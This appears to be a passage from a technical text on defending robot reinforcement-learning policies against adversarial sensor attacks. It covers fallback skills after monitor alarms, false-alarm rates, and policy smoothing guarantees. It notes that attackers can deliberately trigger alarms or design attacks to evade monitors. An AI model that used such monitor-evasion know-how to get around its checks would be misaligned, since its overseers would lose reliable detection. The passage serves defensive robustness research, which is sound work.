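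Whether a skill is safe depends on the robot. Stopping, for example, is safe for a sweeping robot but dangerous for a drone. If the route back is clear, the robot can instead return to its last subgoal, as HiSaRL's shield makes it do. Whichever skill is used, the tester should attack it too, assuming the attacker still controls the sensors that triggered the alarm.

*Physical AI* stresses that an alarm must leave enough time to switch control and correct the robot's course. In the stove experiment, the monitor's alarm came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. That might be enough for someone already watching, but not for someone called from another room.

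Most alarms will probably be false. If one episode in 1,000 involves an attack and 3% of ordinary episodes set off the monitor, there will be about 30 false alarms for every real attack. A response that ruins the episode each time could do more harm than the attacks. An attacker may also set off alarms on purpose to keep the robot standing still. It therefore makes sense for the robot to hold its subgoal after one weak alarm, and to stop or hand over control only when alarms persist or two independent checks agree. The tester should then give the attacker full knowledge of these rules, since monitors that catch ordinary attacks often miss attacks designed to avoid them.

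### Policy smoothing, which needs no alarm

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, protect a policy without detecting anything. They add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation, in training and in use. The attacker may spread perturbations over the episode in any way, and may react to everything that has happened so far, provided that

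$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B$$

If the return reaches some threshold with probability at least p when there is no attack, it does so under any permitted attack with probability at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. With p = 0.95, the guarantee is 74% when B equals σ and 36% when B is twice σ. Individual actions may change under attack, since the guarantee concerns only the final return. Applying the formula at every threshold gives a floor on the average return.

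In Cart-Pole and a one-point version of Pong, this guaranteed minimum score was higher than the score an undefended agent achieved under attack. In a full game of Pong, the guarantee was too weak to be useful because it assumes that one perturbation can spoil all later rewards, whereas each point is nearly a fresh start.

The theorem covers a policy that remembers its current subgoal. The proof treats the agent and its environment as one system whose next output may depend on the whole history, so the stored subgoal and the step count can be part of that system. The theorem applies only if the attacker cannot alter this memory and the software adds fresh noise to each new reading. Kumar and colleagues tested policies that reread earlier frames, keeping each frame's noise and perturbation fixed after it arrived, but they did not test a hierarchy.

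If both levels read the same sensor, the software should add the noise once, before it copies the reading. If each copy gets separate noise, the same attack counts twice and its total size grows by a factor of √2. To cover tampering with the subgoal, the designer would also have to add noise to the subgoal and count changes to it in B.

The attack budget is the main obstacle. An attacker who shifts 30 features by 0.05 for 500 steps uses a total of about 6.1, which makes the guarantee practically zero at σ = 0.2. Shifting 4 features by the same amount at only 50 high-level decisions uses about 0.71, but the guarantee is still only 3% when p is 0.95. More noise would raise the guarantee for a given p, but it makes the task harder and so lowers p. In tests by Franzmeyer and colleagues, smoothing improved performance under attack by an average of 61% at a budget of 0.05 and only 15% at 0.2. Smoothing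 is best suited to short tasks in which the attacker can make only a few small changes.
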